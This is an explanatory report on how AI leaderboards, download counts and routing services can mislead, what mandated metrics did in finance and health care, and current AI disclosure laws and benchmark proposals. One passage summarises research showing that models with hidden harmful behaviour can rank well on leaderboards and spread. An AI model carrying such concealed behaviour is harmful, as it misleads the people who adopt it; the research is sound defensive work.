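Usage is most informative when customers pay, have tried the alternatives and can easily leave. OpenRouter's customers can switch models without rewriting much of their software, so if thousands of them still pay for a model after cheaper ones appear, it probably does something they need. A surge in use of a free model is much weaker evidence. Popularity within one kind of work is also informative, and OpenRouter ranks models for programming separately.

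Comparing a model with its own past avoids most of the problems with wordiness and token counting. Customers' rejections are also a useful signal. OpenRouter lets customers block a provider, and *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes treating each block as a vote against that provider.

OpenRouter serves only part of the market. Aubakirova and Midha compared its trillion tokens a day with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's own service. A model that most customers buy directly from its developer will look less popular on OpenRouter than it is overall.

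### Downloads, likes and "Trending" on Hugging Face

Hugging Face listed nearly three million models in June 2026, with downloads and likes beside each. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explained in 2024 that the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder as a download, including requests that only check a file without fetching it. A company whose 500 servers each fetch a model every morning therefore adds 15,000 downloads in a 30-day month, as many as 15,000 people who each download it once. Like YouTube's public view count, the download count measures events and is a poor guide to how many people were involved.

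Hugging Face sells publishers the data to count unique downloaders only through *Publisher Analytics*, an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. Counting individuals on a site that anyone can use is harder than counting downloads and raises privacy questions, so the paid add-on doesn't prove that Hugging Face keeps its public count crude in order to sell a more informative one.

The model list can also be sorted by "Trending". In the site's forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, someone guessed that the formula is "probably not publicized". It clearly uses more than download counts, since the second model on the list in June 2026 had 287 downloads and 16 likes. Sorting this way helps people discover new models but is a poor guide to which ones are reliable.

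Hugging Face may soon belong to a company whose models it lists. Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI models and publishes its own Nemotron models, agreed in September 2026 to buy the site for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would support models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's computing.

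Those promises leave open which models the site will list first. Outsiders can check whether the order changes by recording the "Trending" list now and comparing it with the list after the sale. If Nvidia's models rise while their downloads and likes do not, the change of ownership would be a likely reason.

### How rankings can spread harmful models

A high rank also makes people trust a model. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, showed that someone could build a model with hidden harmful behaviour that still ranks well, and that its rank would help it spread. They demonstrated this for four kinds of model, including text and image generators. Their experiments can't show how often anyone attempts such an attack.

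In a review of 24 leaderboards, 13 accepted models from outsiders. In one month of 2025, modified copies of well-known models made up about 38% of Hugging Face's downloads of text-generating models. An individual's compressed version of a Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for the original. A download count shows that a copy is popular, but its users may be relying on the original developer's reputation without checking what the copier changed.

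### One model, several providers

Customers who choose a model by name may get different results depending on which provider runs it. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested each combination of model and provider as a separate system on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. The open model Qwen3.6-27B scored 26 out of 100 on one provider, 62 on another and 68 on a third.

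The first provider, DeepInfra, accepted at most four images per request, but some tasks needed thirteen. The second, CoreWeave, advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but stopped at 32,768. The lowest and highest scores were 42 points apart, about twice the gap between the highest and the 88 scored by the study's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers required thirteen images, so a customer who sends short text questions might notice no difference between the three. They also ran each system only once. In a second comparison, Qwen3.8-27B scored 77 on one provider and 83 on another, but part of the researchers' testing software had changed in between, so they don't attribute the gap to the providers alone.

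The study also shows that a model's rank can depend on whether its score includes failures. GPT-5.6 Luna, which returned a usable response on 117 of the 128 tasks, ranked fifth with failed responses included and first with them excluded.

All three researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and built the test to check its own systems. The company may benefit if buyers conclude that a model's name is a poor guide to how a complete system will perform. None of its products appeared in the ranking, but the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check whether they favour some systems. The third provider is unnamed because its terms prohibit benchmarking. A provider with such a clause can keep a useful comparison from buyers without influencing any marketplace.

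### OpenRouter's scores for providers

In August 2025, OpenRouter began checking tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other software, for errors such as a wrong tool name. Clark reported that providers running the same model differed more than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter published only samples at first and wanted to give providers a chance to respond before it released full datasets.

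This delay spared companies that OpenRouter depends on to serve its customers. It was also reasonable, because providers often need weeks to fix problems with a new model. The gaps between providers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b narrowed considerably within about a month of its release.

According to *Auto Exacto*, all of OpenRouter's model pages now show each provider's speed and tool-call errors, and many also show results on science questions and simulated airline customer service. A provider needs only 45 airline tasks to get a score. If its true success rate were 70%, a score from 45 tasks would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small gaps between providers may be due to chance.

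OpenRouter also uses these measurements for routing. When a request includes tools, it moves providers that do unusually badly to the back of the queue. Oliva (2026) reported in *Auto Exacto* that this cut tool-call errors by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, though the results covered only about two days. A label stating how far each provider had compressed the model would be a poor substitute for these tests, because Oliva found that compression alone had no measurable effect on tool calls, and Willison notes that knowing the level of compression isn't always enough to predict performance.

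Oliva acknowledged that the new routing may favour providers that cost slightly more than the cheapest. Because OpenRouter charges a percentage fee, this would also raise its income, so an outsider could not tell whether the change was meant to improve service or increase revenue. The interests of OpenRouter and its customers conflict when a provider uses 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks, which Oliva says happens occasionally. The customer pays for the extra tokens, the model rises in the token ranking, and OpenRouter collects a larger fee. As of March 2026, OpenRouter reported such cases to providers but did not count them against a provider in routing. There is no evidence that the fee was the reason, and the extra tokens may come from temporary faults in new models.

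### Hosts that both rank and route

OpenRouter usually chooses among providers of a model that the customer has already picked. Arena's product Max picks the model for the customer. Arena trains Max on its visitors' votes, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. A model developer may now pay Arena for testing and also depend on it for customers.

A router is like a default order that shows the customer only the first item. Running one could make Arena more careful, because businesses that get bad answers can leave. It could also tempt Arena to save money. Suppose customers pay Arena a fixed price per request, and one model costs Arena half as much as another. Choosing the cheaper model is harmless when the two are equally good, but Arena would also gain by choosing it when its answers are slightly worse, and few customers would notice.

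There is no direct evidence that Arena's fees have influenced Max. A researcher could test for such influence by sending the same requests to Max and to the models that Arena ranks highest for that kind of work, then comparing the answers. Max should sometimes choose a lower-ranked model because it is faster or cheaper for the customer. It would be suspicious if Max favored developers that buy evaluations over others whose models are similar in quality, speed and price, but Arena doesn't disclose which developers buy evaluations.

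## What mandatory metrics did in other markets

OpenRouter can choose whether to tell customers what a completed task costs, and Arena can choose whether to say who buys its evaluations. In some other markets, regulators require a standard disclosure metric and set its definition and display. Such rules have existed long enough in leveraged trading, health care and investment funds to show how firms respond.

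### The share of accounts that lose money

A contract for difference (CFD) pays a customer the change in the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, without the customer owning it. The customer puts up only a fraction of the asset's value, so a small price movement can cause a large gain or loss. In May 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ordered firms that sell CFDs to the public to publish the percentage of accounts that lose money. The order took effect that August.

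ESMA (2018) also set the wording and the calculation. The firm must state what percentage "of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider". It recalculates the figure every three months for the previous 12 months. An account has lost money if its profits and losses on CFDs, including positions that are still open, total less than zero after all charges. The firm leaves out accounts that held no CFD, and it ignores deposits, withdrawals and gains on other products.

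These details matter a great deal. Suppose a firm has five accounts.

| Account | Closed CFD trades | Open CFD positions | Charges | Other products | Under ESMA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +£300 | −£400 | £10 | None | Lost money |
| B | +£100 | None | £120 | None | Lost money |
| C | −£50 | None | £10 | +£500 | Lost money |
| D | +£200 | None | £20 | None | Made money |
| E | None | None | None | None | Not counted |

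ESMA's rule counts three of four accounts as having lost money, so the firm must publish a loss rate of 75%. If it could ignore open positions and charges and include other products, it could say that none of its five customers had lost money.

ESMA also required firms to print the figure in type at least as large as most of the text around it, so they can't put it in a footnote. A firm with no customers in the previous year has to say that 74–89% of accounts lose money, the range for the industry. A firm with a bad record would therefore gain little by starting again under a new name.

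The percentage of clients who lose money doesn't show how much they lose. It would be 75% whether those clients lost £50 each or £5,000 each. Firms can also place a more flattering number beside the mandatory one. Finance Magnates' *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* describes how the German broker Ayondo added, just below the compulsory warning, that 70.1% of its losing clients had lost less than £100. This was useful information, but Ayondo didn't say how much the other 29.9% had lost.

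### Did the warning change what customers did?

The evidence on customers is limited. ESMA found that a smaller share of accounts made a profit in August 2018, the first month of the new rules, than in August 2017, according to LeapRate's *ESMA admits* (2018).

This comparison doesn't isolate the warning's effect. On the same day, ESMA limited how much customers could borrow, made firms close positions once losses reached a set level, and banned sign-up bonuses. Market conditions also change from month to month. The warning is also supposed to persuade some people not to trade. If it deterred 1,000 people, 800 of whom would have lost money, 800 fewer people would lose, but the percentage at a firm where 80% of accounts lose money would stay the same. A better test would be whether a firm attracts fewer new customers after its published percentage gets worse.

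Some customers may have left for firms that ESMA's rules didn't cover. Half of the traders polled by a Polish brokers' association had considered moving their accounts outside the EU, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA's Effects Are Being Felt*. Brokers have an interest in reporting this, and traders who considered moving may not have moved. The borrowing limits are also a likelier reason to leave than the risk warning. When France's market regulator, the AMF, adopted its own version of the restrictions in 2019, it noted that ESMA knew firms were starting to offer other speculative products that the rules didn't cover.

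### Stars for nursing homes

Medicare, the US public health insurance system for retired and disabled people, has published star ratings for nursing homes since 2008. State inspectors visit the homes, but at first the homes themselves reported their staffing and most of the figures on residents' health, such as how many had bedsores.

Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars rose from a little over a third to nearly half. Medicare grades inspections on a curve within each state, so the rise had to come from the parts of the rating that relied largely on the homes' own reports. Some homes may really have hired more nurses or improved care, but the ratings alone could not show how many did.

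In 2015 Medicare responded by making high scores on the health measures harder to get. In 2018 it began taking staffing levels from payroll records, because it is harder for a home to invent employees on its payroll than to exaggerate on a form. The health measures remained easier to manipulate, because the staff who look after residents also record their condition. SIEPR's *What's behind that five-star rating?* mentions that California sued Brookdale Senior Living, one of the largest chains, in 2021 for manipulating its ratings.

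### Bonuses for highly rated insurers

Medicare also rates Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that people can choose instead of its own coverage. Each plan gets one to five stars, in half-star steps, for access to care, preventive care, medical results, management of chronic conditions and patients' experience. Since 2012 the government has paid insurers more if their plans have high ratings. These bonuses grew from $3 billion in 2015 to over $12 billion in 2025, according to *Medicare Advantage* (2026) by Arnold Ventures, which found little evidence that they have improved quality and recommends cutting their cost. Enrollment in these plans also grew over the decade, so higher ratings explain only part of the increase.

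An insurer can improve its rating by enrolling healthier people. Suppose two insurers provide identical care, and blood pressure is under control in 80% of their healthier members and 50% of their sicker ones. An insurer with three healthier members for every sicker one would score 72.5%, while one with the opposite mix would score 57.5%.

Fioretti and Wang (2020), in *Performance Pay in Insurance Markets*, found that highly rated insurers responded to the bonuses by varying their premiums between counties to attract healthier people. The supply of highly rated plans shifted towards the healthiest counties. The rating did not adjust for these differences in health.

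*Subsidy Design, Price Setting, and Quality Provision* is more favourable, estimating from 2010 to 2017 data that linking payments to quality raised both quality and overall welfare. The two findings are compatible, because average quality could improve while people in less healthy counties had fewer good plans to choose from. Adjusting for members' health would reduce the reward for selecting healthier members without removing the reward for better care.

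### How to weight the parts of a score

*Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2022) studies a different weakness of the plan ratings. Medicare changed the formula every year from 2009, which let Vatter observe how customers and insurers reacted. New customers were about 20% more likely to choose a five-star plan than an otherwise identical two-star one. Insurers quickly put more money into whatever the formula rewarded.

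The formula gave a lot of weight to managing chronic conditions, but customers cared more about good medical results.

| | Chronic conditions | Medical results | Score if chronic conditions count for 70% | Score if medical results count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Plan B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

A regulator using the first weighting would recommend plan A to customers who would be happier with plan B. Replacing the stars with scores to one decimal place would not help, because the plans would still be in the wrong order. Vatter found that 22.4% of real plans had an alternative with fewer stars that customers would have considered better. Incomplete information about quality cost the average customer about $186 a year. Plans being in the wrong order caused 95% of that loss, and customers being unable to tell apart plans with the same number of stars caused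 the other 5%.

The weights also affect what insurers improve. If raising either score by a point costs the same, an insurer under the first weighting will spend on chronic conditions, where each point adds 0.7 to its rating. Customers who use the second weighting value that improvement at only 0.3.

Vatter then calculated which rating system would maximize the sum of customers' gains and insurers' profits. Keeping Medicare's weights and moving only the cutoffs between stars achieved little more than a third of the possible gain. A single pass/fail badge with better weights achieved 94% of it in an earlier version of the paper and 98% in the final version (Vatter 2025). The best weights are closer to customers' preferences than Medicare's are, but don't match those preferences exactly. If the formula gives too much weight to something an insurer finds expensive to improve, the insurer may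 accept a lower rating and let its quality fall.

The badge in this study gives plans of different quality the same rating, as a host paid by commission might. But a host lowers the cutoff so that mediocre items can sell, whereas Vatter's regulator raises it so that mediocre insurers have to improve. Vatter's best system has five levels. At first, 62.6% of existing plans would be at the lowest level, and an estimated 26.5% would remain there after insurers responded. This strategy depends on weak competition. In the average county, two firms had 90% of customers, and Vatter estimates that a coarse rating loses its advantage over full information once a market has about five firms.

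These are predictions from a model, and most of the gain goes to insurers. In the 2022 version, customers gained $147 per Medicare member per year and insurers gained $523, partly because customers who can recognise a better plan will pay more for it. The model assumes that customers know roughly what the stars measure. When Vatter dropped that assumption and looked for the system with the best worst-case outcome, Medicare's existing design did nearly as well.

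Medicare may have meant to steer people towards better care for diabetes or heart disease because people underestimate how much of it they will need. Vatter's calculations suggest that a rating is an inefficient way to do this, since customers give less weight to stars that reflect someone else's priorities. A subsidy that led insurers to spend just over five cents of each dollar on chronic care would achieve more.

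### Standard returns for mutual funds

Until 1988, US mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares or bonds, could advertise their returns over whichever period made them look best. For example, a fund that gained 25% a year for three years in the middle of a decade and nothing in the other seven could have advertised that it nearly doubled investors' money in three years.

The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New Rules for Mutual Funds* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would require any advertisement showing a share or bond fund's performance to include its average annual return over the last one, five and ten years. If the good years in the example were the fourth to the sixth, these figures would be 0%, 4.6% and 6.9%. The SEC also required funds that invest for income to calculate their yields by the same method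 as each other and to advertise their total returns as well. A yield leaves out any fall in the value of the bonds a fund owns, so a fund could previously advertise a healthy yield while its investors lost money.

Two of the five commissioners warned that total returns could mislead too, because falling interest rates had made recent returns on bonds unusually high. The funds' trade association wanted to exempt share funds. A fund could avoid the rule by not mentioning performance, and some had already stopped mentioning it after the stock market crash of 1987.

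The rule has largely removed a fund's choice of dates. The period must be at least a year long and end with the latest calendar quarter, and a fund may add other periods only if it shows them no more prominently. But the fund still chooses when to advertise, and the standard periods make some times more attractive for advertising than others.

*Past Performance May Be an Illusion* (Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, 2016) illustrates why. Suppose a fund returns −4%, 5%, 4% and 3% in successive quarters, or about 8% for the year, and then loses 2% in the next quarter. Its advertised one-year return rises to about 10%, because the 4% loss no longer counts. One fund manager, Jerome Heppelmann, told the Wall Street Journal that he was "very anxious to roll off" a bad quarter from early 2002. His fund's annualized five-year return rose from 2.8% at the end of 2005 to 6.4% at the end of 2006.

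Phillips and colleagues used data on US funds from 1992 to 2010 to test whether investors notice if a reported return has changed because of new performance or because an old month has dropped out. They found that money flowed into funds when an old loss dropped out of the one-, three- or five-year return. (Funds usually publish a three-year return by choice.) Investors reacted more than twice as strongly to returns from 13, 37 and 61 months earlier, which had just dropped out, as to returns from other past months, and at least as strongly as to the latest month's performance.

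Funds took advantage of this by advertising more when an old loss had just dropped out of the reporting period and improved their figures. They tended to raise fees at the same time by withdrawing discounts, so existing investors paid more for the same fund. Standard returns changed which number investors followed but did not stop them from chasing past performance. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton note that people still tend to choose funds on past returns, despite compulsory warnings that these do not predict future ones.

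The rule also applies to each fund separately, so companies can still choose which funds to keep open. Suppose a company opens 16 funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year, and closes any fund that falls short. After three years it will have about two funds left, each with a perfect record. Its advertisements for them will be accurate but won't mention the closed funds. Private testing on Arena allows the same kind of selective disclosure. A standard definition can't prevent it unless firms also have to report what they closed.

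The SEC has revised the standard several times. In its 2001 rule, the SEC added after-tax returns to some disclosures and estimated that taxes took more than two and a half percentage points a year from the average share fund's return. From March 2004, advertisements had to say that current performance might be lower or higher than the figures shown (Investment Executive, *SEC amends fund advertising rules*). The SEC last amended the advertising rule in November 2024 (Federal Register, 2025), and the basic design has lasted more than 35 years.

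### Telling users how a ranking works

Other laws let the host choose the metric but require it to disclose how its display works. Since July 2020, an EU regulation has required online marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main factors that determine their rankings and explain why those factors matter more than others. The host must also say whether businesses can pay to influence their position. Consumer rules that took effect in May 2022 require marketplaces to give shoppers similar information in a place they can reach directly from the search results. The same rules ban paid placement in search results unless the host clearly discloses it. The EU's Digital Services Act extended the duty to explain rankings to cover the systems that recommend content on online platforms.

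None of these laws makes a host publish its formula, so much depends on what "main factors" means. The EU rules require a host to explain the relative importance of each factor, which is more than Trivago's vague note about payments did. But relative importance can be ambiguous. The two experts in the Trivago case disagreed about whether price or the fee mattered more, and a host in that position could choose whichever method of measuring importance put the fee second.

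Users may also find the explanation hard to act on. Someone who learns that fees influence a hotel ranking still doesn't know which hotels they moved up, or how far. A label on each paid position is more useful because it appears beside the item it describes.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The FTC has tried to protect the data behind ratings. Its rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024, and each violation can cost more than $53,000. It prohibits six practices, which National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) sets out:

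- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- publishing reviews by a company's own staff or their relatives without disclosing the connection
- running a supposedly independent review site that belongs to a company it reviews
- suppressing negative reviews while implying that the published ones are complete
- trading in fake followers, likes or views

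The FTC was slow to use the rule. It took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. DLA Piper (2025) describes a template for the letters that gave the example of a company paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

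The first cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews written by its employees and giving customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The final order includes a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest, the FTC said. In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the company invented local repair businesses, and its staff and their relatives gave them five-star ratings.

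Both companies were rated parties accused of faking their own reviews. The clothing retailer Shein is closer to a host whose revenue depends on what it displays, because it publishes reviews of products it sells. In November the FTC alleged that Shein automatically approved certain four- and five-star reviews while checking those with one to three stars further. Shein also left out reviews of products that customers had returned, according to Radar Digital's *FTC formalizes US$ 100 million settlement with Shein* (2026). Reviews from customers who returned a product because it fell apart are among the most useful a site could have.

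Shein agreed to pay $100 million without admitting liability, and a court still has to approve the settlement. The company told the Associated Press that it disagreed with aspects of the FTC's description of its business (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The payment also covers allegations about late deliveries, customer service and the origin of cotton, so it gives little idea of what suppressing reviews costs a company.

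The rule does not cover how a host turns genuine reviews into a score, so it does not ban rounding 4.1 up to 4.5 or sorting by whichever measure brings in the most money. The FTC can still pursue misleading displays under its general ban on deceptive practices, as it did with Sitejabber, but it has to prove deception case by case.

### What makes a mandate work

The rules differ in how much they leave to the firm.

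| Rule | What the firm can still choose | Who supplies the data | Where people see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFD loss percentage | What to put beside the warning | The firm, from its own accounts | In the advertisement, in normal-size type |
| Nursing-home stars | How to record residents' health | Inspectors, payroll records and the home | On a government website |
| Medicare plan stars | Which members to attract, and what to improve | Insurers, surveys and Medicare | Where people compare plans |
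| Mutual fund returns | When to advertise, and which funds to close | The fund, but outsiders can check it against published prices | In any advertisement that shows performance |
| EU ranking duties | How to describe the factors | The host | Often a click away |

A firm will look for whatever the definition leaves out, so a regulator has to consider how a firm could improve the number without improving the product. ESMA's definition rules out several of these methods. The SEC stopped funds from choosing the dates their advertised returns covered, but funds could still choose when to advertise. Requiring a chart of each year's returns could reduce that advantage, because a loss would stay visible for a decade. The SEC later added such a chart to funds' prospectuses, according to the trade association ICI, but few people read a prospectus as readily as an advertisement.

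Data that the firm does not control is best, but data that outsiders can check may be enough. A fund calculates its own return, but a false figure would not match the prices it publishes every day. A nursing home's count of bedsores is harder for outsiders to check. In Gujarat, random repeat measurements made auditors more honest, even though the auditors still supplied the original figures. An inspector could check a nursing home's health records the same way, by examining a few residents without warning.

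Displaying a metric prominently helps only if it is the right metric. Investors paid close attention to standard returns, so a misleading change in them moved a lot of money. The loss percentage is at least as prominent, but nobody has shown how much it influences people. Regulators could measure this by testing several versions on real customers before choosing one, much as a labour market tested six rating questions.

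Regulators have to revise these rules because firms adapt to them and because some turn out to be impractical. ESMA had to allow a shorter warning within months because some advertising sites limited the number of characters, according to Mondaq's *CFDs* (2018). But each revision makes it harder to compare a firm's results with its earlier ones, and an insurer that expects the weights to change next year has less reason to make an improvement that takes three years. Regulators can reduce both problems by announcing changes well in advance and publishing the old and new figures side by side for a year or two.

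## Standard disclosure metrics for AI

As of December 2026, the EU and the three US states that regulate the largest AI developers require them to write documents and, in some cases, test their models, but developers choose the tests and how to score them. None of these regulators requires a standard figure like the loss percentage on CFD advertisements.

### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). They must give it to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. The minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* include some numbers, such as the computing used in training, but none that measure quality.

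The act sets stricter duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. These providers must evaluate their models and describe the criteria, metrics and results, according to the copy of the annex published by DATUREX, a German consultancy. Two companies could comply using completely different metrics.

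The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which appeared in Italy as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). Companies that sign it promise to keep their documentation up to date and inform businesses that build on their models. The Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets out a fixed form for summarising training data, which is the nearest thing to a standard public disclosure. The form makes the summaries easier to compare, but it doesn't cover how well the models work.

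Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

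The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its heaviest requirements on developers that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments that includes the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard test, although its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

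New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains, so it requires almost the same documents. But the amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a new state office add reporting and publication requirements. New York could therefore introduce a standard metric without passing another law, at least if the metric concerned safety.

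Illinois followed in July 2026 and added an annual audit.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Documents | Tests | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force and enforceable | Technical file for regulators; public summary of training data | Required for models with systemic risk; the provider picks the method | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Public safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer describes and reports its own assessments | None |
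| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | As in California | None, but a state office can add requirements |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed; framework and audits start in 2028 | Similar to California's, with summaries that software can read | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | None |

All four laws apply to companies that train or supply models, so ranking models creates no duties for Arena or OpenRouter. Nvidia might be covered as a developer, but that wouldn't affect how Hugging Face orders its list, even if Nvidia buys the site.

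These laws also do little about private testing. In California, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer that tries 27 variants on Arena probably doesn't have to report any of them. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, so a regulator would have to use general consumer law to challenge an inflated leaderboard score.

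The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Audits and who pays for them

Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier proposals failed in California and New York. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly audit by an independent firm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from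 relying on developers' own documents to checking them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any conflicts of interest among its staff. The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

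These rules would bar an auditor that owned shares in its client, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it directly, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Unlike the Gujarat reform, the Illinois law doesn't require random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It also doesn't require the parties to publish the fee, though Kovbasyuk's model of seller-paid ratings suggests they should.

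The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but doesn't have to rerun the developer's tests. A developer could pass the audit by faithfully carrying out a weak test.

Competent auditors may be hard to find at first. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. They might want credible audits to distinguish them from careless rivals, or might prefer a rule that lets them choose their own auditors.

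### Proposals for labels, grades and exams

A food label works because every manufacturer reports the same nutrients, measured in the same way. In 2018 Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed a "nutrition label" for the data used to train AI systems. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and its results under different conditions. Model cards became common, and the state laws let developers publish the required information in them. But each developer still decides what to measure, so model cards have common headings but, unlike food labels, no common measurements.

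Other organisations have proposed grades. MLCommons, an industry group, launched a safety test called AILuminate in 2024. It compares how often a system gives unsafe answers with the rate for a reference system, then assigns one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The group's members include Google and Microsoft, whose models it can grade. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts give AI companies letter grades, and no company got better than a C+ in 2025. MLCommons may have reason to be lenient and the institute to be strict, but the grades don't prove that either was.

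Official institutes could set the measurement method. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. If NIST also defined a standard benchmark, developers covered by California's law would have to describe how they take national standards into account, but they wouldn't have to use the benchmark.

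*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. A network of validators would test models on secret questions, in a sealed environment that is identical for every model. Each round would replace a fixed share of the questions, and the retired ones could become public so that others could check them. Developers would pay only for the computing. A report would give separate scores for areas such as mathematics and coding.

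This design removes much of the evaluator's reason to please a developer, because the fee covers costs and every developer pays on the same terms. Validators would still need an income, and some might work for the companies they test. Wohnig and colleagues warn that benchmark creators may collude with model developers. They also cite Moody's as an example of credible oversight in finance, which is an awkward choice because bond issuers pay Moody's for their ratings.

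### Turning one test into a required number

Google researchers published a possible standard metric in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each containing an original question and three close variants.

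The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on it. Developers would rather advertise the single-try score, but someone who wants to automate a routine task needs a measure closer to the stricter one.

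A mandate would have to fix the number of tries, because developers free to choose would pick a smaller number to get a higher score. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated how often four of the six tries, picked at random, would all be right. Suppose a model answers three questions in a group of four correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once. It has answered correctly 23 times out of 24, or 96%. But four tries picked from the six on the fourth question would avoid the mistake only a third of the time, so the group scores 33%. With two tries, it would score 67%.

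The setup matters as much. Many models let the customer choose how much effort they spend on reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Single try, highest effort | All 16 tries, highest effort | All 16 tries, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |

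GPT-6.2 Astra is the most consistent of these models at the highest effort setting but third at low effort. If a disclosure rule let developers choose the setting, they could advertise a score that customers on a cheaper setting don't get. The rule could require the score at the default setting alongside the best score. It would also have to specify whether the model may use tools and, for an open model, which provider ran it.

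A required score must also apply to one exact version of a model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the 16-try measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Testers who request a model by name can also get a different version. Before the researchers ran the final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The state laws require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer sets the threshold for that in its framework. A standard metric would need a stricter rule, such as requiring a new report after any change that customers can't undo.

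GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, because a different set of 136 groups would have given a somewhat different score. The models in second, third and fourth place scored 86.9%, 85.8% and 83.4%, with margins of 5 to 6 points, so their order may be due to chance. All the models answered the same questions, so a direct comparison of two of them can be more precise than their separate margins suggest. Halving the margins would take about four times as many groups. A regulator could require developers to show the margin beside the score and forbid them to claim a higher place than a rival when chance could explain the difference.

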